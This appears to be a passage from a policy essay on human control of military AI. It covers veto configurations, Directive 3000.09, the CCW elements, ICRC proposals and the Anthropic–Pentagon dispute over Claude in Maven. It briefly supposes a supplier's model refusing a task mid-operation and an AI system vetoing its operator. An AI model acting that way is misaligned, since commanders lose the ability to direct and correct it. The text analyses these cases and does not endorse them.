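There seem to be few published replies to Christen and colleagues. By 2024 PhilPapers, a philosophy index with incomplete citation records, listed one work that cited them, on whether military robots should look human. The most important objections come from related debates about autonomy and command.

One is that a person whom a machine can overrule is no longer in control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and stresses that it depends on who is meant and at what level. A binding veto takes control of the crash site away from the operator, but it may give the police commander more control if the commander set the rule that the system enforces, because no operator can now depart from it. On this view, "AI controlling humans" is a misleading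 description of configuration C, because control passes to whoever decided what counts as a clear error. If that was a programmer who chose to count people and ignore their ages, the commander may not have gained any control either.

Military officers could object that the arrangement disrupts the chain of command. An operator who receives an order from a superior can reply that there are children in the park, and the superior can withdraw the order. Software cannot respond to that reply if it does not represent the presence of children as relevant. Christen and colleagues place the AI system at the oversight level, where they otherwise put commanders, but it does not bear a commander's responsibility and may not understand the mission as a commander would. It would be safer to treat its veto as a standing order from a named officer who answers for the rule and has the authority to suspend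 it.

Responsibility is also less clear than the second argument for configuration C suggests. If an operator overrides a warning and is wrong, a written record will show that the machine was right, while an operator who gives way and hits the park can say that the system advised it. An operator who expects an inquiry therefore has a reason to yield, much as tennis officials leaned towards the less troublesome mistake. The operator could then be blamed for defying the machine without having had much real freedom to do so.

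Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt the fairer rule that responsibility should not exceed authority. If the system can only warn, the operator keeps the authority and most of the responsibility. If its veto is binding, the people who wrote and approved the veto rule should answer for whatever it prevents the operator from doing. If the operator can override the veto, responsibility falls between these two cases, depending on whether the operator had time to do so. With three seconds left, the operator cannot consult anyone, so the commander has to decide before the match which sites the system may block and where the drone will come down if the operator does not reply.

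## What military rules and treaty talks require of the human

A commander who decides before a mission what a system may strike or block must also follow rules from their own government, its allies and international law. Most rules written for AI in war concern autonomous weapons, while Maven and similar software only recommend targets, so it matters whether a text covers such software as well as what it requires of a person.

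### The American directive

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is probably the best-known national policy on autonomous weapons. Its central rule is that designers must build these weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (version of 25 January 2023, cited in Sari 2026).

This does not mean that a person must approve every strike, although officials have sometimes given that impression. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against small drones, told reporters that the military had no authority to take a human out of the loop. But *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), an article by a US Army lawyer, points out that the loop appears nowhere in the department's policy. By 2024 the department's chief AI officer, Craig Martell, no longer thought it possible to keep a human in the loop for every autonomous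 decision. American diplomats had told the UN talks in 2018 that "appropriate" was a flexible term because the right amount of judgment varies with the weapon and the situation.

The directive also requires developers to test a weapon in realistic conditions and show that it completes its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If the weapon can't, it must stop or ask the operator for further input. Trained operators need a readily understandable display and clear procedures for switching the weapon on and off. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

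These duties largely don't apply to Maven. Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected, and such weapons generally don't need the senior approval. Software that ranks targets for many weapons may not count as a weapon system. DiNapoli sees a regulatory gap in "target development", the work of finding and describing possible targets before an attack. The outdated record of the school in Minab went through the American system at this stage.

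Even where the directive applies, an operator may contribute very little. DiNapoli describes the Army's C-RAM, a gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies the target, but the gun soon fires hundreds of rounds automatically. A former operator said the task approached the limits of human reaction time. DiNapoli argues that the department should replace the idea of a human in the loop with meaningful human control as its standard for targeting, and that the department already applies such a standard in a disjointed form.

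That standard would also cover design. In 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* hit an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew and later charged the captain and a chief petty officer. But civilian investigators found that the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. In the mode the crew was using, a sailor at one station could take over the steering from a sailor at another without that sailor's agreement. Nobody responsible for developing or introducing the system is known to have faced consequences.

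### Principles that cover recommendations

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, has a wider scope because it covers military AI in general. This includes software that generates recommendations, so the declaration applies to Maven. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but it does not bind them.

The declaration calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI so that they "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations" of the system. The training should help them make judgments suited to the context and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration also asks states to test their systems rigorously and to be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways.

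If officials are right that some staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence before the Minab strike, their training fell short of the declaration's standard. Being able to switch Maven off would not have helped, because the system showed no sign of malfunctioning.

NATO's 2021 AI strategy sets out similar principles. They require appropriate judgment and care, clear human responsibility, and applications that people can understand, trace and deactivate. NATO's communications agency announced in 2025 that it had bought a version of Maven, so the principles apply to much the same software. The alliance does not fix one level of control for every situation, which is sensible because an officer reviewing a naval base over several days can do far more than a crew facing a missile. But no one can judge whether control was "appropriate" until someone has decided what the situation required.

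France, a NATO member, would ban weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, according to the Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice*. For "partially autonomous" weapons, it accepts control through policies and measures throughout the system's life.

### What the Red Cross asks for

In the ICRC's view, humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. Users must be able to anticipate, direct and limit what the weapon will do, but the ICRC does not insist that a person steer each weapon or approve each shot. On this view, a weapon whose effects nobody can foresee is unlawful, even if its operator is attentive.

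The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also proposes two rules that go beyond existing law. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people, meaning any weapon that a person's presence can trigger or whose target profile represents a person. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not endanger civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces and criminals would acquire these weapons. It made the case again in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (3 December 2026).

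The other rule would limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers in the morning, but by the afternoon it may be carrying schoolchildren. A tank is much less likely to stop being a lawful target.

Neither rule would cover Maven, because a person approves its targets. Even if the second rule had applied, it would not have saved the school, because the database listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, which would presumably count as military by nature. But the existing duty to take feasible precautions applies to any attack, whatever software helped to plan it.

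| Text | What people must do | What they must know | What they must be able to stop | Does it cover Maven? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Exercise "appropriate" judgment over force | How to read and operate the weapon | The weapon, through clear procedures | Doubtful |
| Political Declaration | Make judgments suited to the context | The system's capabilities and limits | A system that behaves in unintended ways | Yes, but it is not binding |
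| NATO principles | Use judgment and care, and take responsibility | Enough to understand and trace the system's output | The same | Yes |
| ICRC proposals | Control the effects of each attack | What those effects will be | Effects beyond what the law allows | No |

### What the UN expert group agreed

The UN expert group on autonomous weapons, which works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, spent 30 days of formal meetings over three years on "elements of an instrument". It adopted the non-binding text by consensus, officially on 4 September 2026, although the chair had stopped the clock and the session continued into the early hours of 5 September.

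The wording on human control changed late in the talks. The December draft of the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" throughout a weapon's life. By September 2026, the phrase had become "control and human judgment".

The delegations cared about this change of word order, and an automatic transcript of the debate, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records their reasons. Israel objected that the old phrase could imply continuing human control while the weapon operates. Britain argued that humans provide only some of the controls that keep a weapon lawful, and that human judgment is the critical thing. Portugal thought that control must be inherently human, and Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged states to attach "human" to both words. Greece preferred the old order but accepted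 the new one because the accompanying text made clear that people exercise the control.

In the new order, a software limit, such as a boundary on a map that a drone cannot cross, could more easily count as control. A person would still have to judge where to put the boundary, but the operator on duty might have nothing to do.

Ireland proposed that people remain able to act on their judgment throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that this was impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. Singapore is right about a single interception, but a crew could still switch the system off between interceptions, so a weaker version of Ireland's condition would have been workable.

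The draft listed practical measures, such as limits on a weapon's targets, area, duration and scale of operation. The ICRC regarded these as the minimum for every autonomous weapon. Canada did not see them as existing or cumulative obligations, and Bangladesh warned that phrases such as "can limit" could make safeguards optional. The ICRC also pointed out that the text set no maximum area or time, so a limit could still allow a weapon to operate across a whole province for a month.

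The December draft also called for measures against automation bias, and for states to prevent and mitigate unintended bias "as much as possible". An army could satisfy this wording by giving its operators an hour's lecture, even if the lecture didn't help them catch more of the machine's mistakes.

The text became weaker in its final days. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version lost its references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for the changes. According to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, the United States wanted flexibility on how people exercise judgment.

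The loss of predictability matters most for human control. A month earlier, the ICRC had called adequate predictability and reliability essential to meaningful human control. The adopted text still requires that people *can* understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair explained on 3 September that actual understanding is difficult to ensure. A good manual might therefore satisfy the requirement even if the operator had not read it.

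### Why systems that recommend fall outside

The definition of an autonomous weapon largely determines which systems the elements cover. An earlier wording by the group's chair, quoted by Sari, describes a system that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operating the ...". According to a United Nations transcript, the chair put on record on 4 September that the definition depends on a system's capability rather than the purpose it was designed for. On that reading, the elements would cover an air-defence system that can fire automatically, even when its crew keeps it in manual mode.

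The definition excludes attacks on a specific target or group that the personnel have determined, such as a particular formation of tanks. It still covers attacks in which they choose only a category, such as "enemy tanks", and the system decides which ones to attack. In another United Nations transcript, one delegation explained the exclusion by saying that when personnel have determined the target, "the critical targeting judgment has already been made by the human".

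That is the point in dispute for Maven, because a hurried reviewer who approves a recommended site has formally determined the target but may have exercised very little judgment. If an army connected Maven to drones and let them attack Maven's highest-ranked targets without approval, the combined system might meet the definition. The army could then avoid the definition by adding someone to approve every target. Police in Spain could avoid the country's legal rules on automated decisions in a similar way.

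### The case for a treaty and the case against

At the Review Conference of 16–20 November 2026, states had to decide what to do with the elements. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, and any one of the convention's 128 parties can block a decision.

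The compromise gives the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028. The group will develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, and in 2028 it will recommend whether that instrument should be binding, according to A News. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had backed negotiations the month before in a UN General Assembly committee.

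Supporters of a treaty argue that existing law was written for people. It places duties on states and individuals, so it may be unclear who has broken the law when a machine selects the target. Panama told the expert group that human control is needed to determine who is legally responsible for a violation. Austria feared that states would take a "myriad of national approaches" to the same law, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch (2026) and Stop Killer Robots add that armed forces are already deploying these weapons, and that rules will be harder to introduce once military practice depends on the weapons.

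The United States and Russia reply that existing law is enough and prefer national guidelines. Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control is important for complying with the law, but that each state should decide what form that control takes. It also argued that autonomous weapons have big advantages and can reduce harm. China supports a treaty in principle, but only "when conditions are ripe", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*. Turkey joined the September consensus on the understanding that "control and human judgment" set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control.

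The opponents are right that autonomous weapons are already subject to law, but that law leaves open how much a person must know about a weapon before activating it. Russia may also be right that some autonomous weapons would cause less harm than the alternatives, although it offered the meeting no evidence. Neither point shows that each state should define human control for itself, because a state that uses these weapons has an obvious reason to set a low standard.

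A binding text could be just as vague, which weakens its supporters' case. If states turned the September elements into a treaty unchanged, the treaty would still contain no measure of adequate judgment. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would change much more, which helps explain why it is harder to agree on.

Supporters of a treaty could take the matter to the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. Stop Killer Robots identified this route before the conference. A treaty made there would bind only the states that joined, and the main military powers might well stay out.

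### What Trump and Xi agreed

Two of those powers discussed the subject in November 2026, when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account of the talks, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

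The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. The specific military commitment is therefore known only from Bessent's statement, although China's general phrase is on record.

A written version would have been only slightly more useful, because a person who confirmed every target without looking would still be "involved". The United States and China have been more precise about nuclear weapons. In November 2024, the White House said that Xi and President Biden had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use them. DiNapoli notes that a White House framework from the same year prohibited US agencies from using AI to remove the human "in the loop" for actions critical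 to the president's decision. Human control is easier to define here because a known person makes a single decision.

### Who controls a military model

Governments also disagree with companies about who should set the limits. Anthropic, whose model Claude reportedly ran within Maven, asked for assurances that the US government would not use the model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a company's products from defence work.

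The courts have so far reached different results under different laws. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The Next Web reported that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

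The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. This concern is serious because a commander needs to know that a system will behave in operations as it did in testing, and a supplier that can change the model is outside the chain of command. If the model refused a task in the middle of an operation, the refusal would act as a veto by someone who doesn't answer to any officer.

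But Anthropic's condition on autonomous weapons was also a form of human control, because it would have kept a person involved in the decision to attack. Without it, the main limits are the government's own policies. One of these, Directive 3000.09, permits autonomous weapons if the level of human judgment is "appropriate". Even if Anthropic had won the dispute, it would have had little control over how carefully officers reviewed Claude's suggestions, because a ban on fully autonomous weapons does not cover targets that people approve.

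The supplier usually knows most about where the model fails, while the state has legal authority over its use and answers for the results. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires at least one person to have both the understanding and the responsibility. A contract could help by locking the model version for a mission and requiring the supplier to disclose the model's known failures to a named officer. That would address the government's worry about interference, but it would not settle whether a company may refuse to sell a model for certain uses. The courts have not settled that question in general either, because they were ruling on the designations.

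### Which requirements an inspector could check

Some of these requirements can already be tested. An inspector could check whether senior officials reviewed a weapon under Directive 3000.09 and whether its operators can switch it off. Trials could show how often the weapon stays within the area and time its commander intended. Among the rules on autonomous weapons, the directive probably comes closest to providing a usable test, through its engineering requirements rather than its famous phrase about judgment.

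The ICRC's proposed ban is also fairly easy to test, since an inspector could examine what the weapon's software is programmed to detect. Some cases would be hard, such as a program that attacks motorcycles, because its target description doesn't include a person even though a moving motorcycle nearly always has a rider.

The phrases about the human mind are the hardest to test. No inspector could measure whether judgment was "appropriate" or whether an officer "sufficiently" understood a system without first choosing a threshold. The United States has a good reason for not choosing one threshold for everything, but each force could still set one for each system before using it. For example, a force might require that reviewers of a target list have at least ten minutes per site and catch nine out of ten planted errors at wartime speed. If they caught only five, the system would fail the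 test, and the force would have to slow down, retrain its staff or improve the display.

An air-defence crew could never meet a ten-minute rule, so its commander would need a different measure, such as how often the crew holds fire when friendly aircraft appear in surprise trials. Publishing these figures could help an enemy, but a force could show them in confidence to its parliament or an independent inspector. Neither the September elements nor the Political Declaration requires anyone to set such figures, and the expert group has until 2028 to decide whether its instrument should do so.
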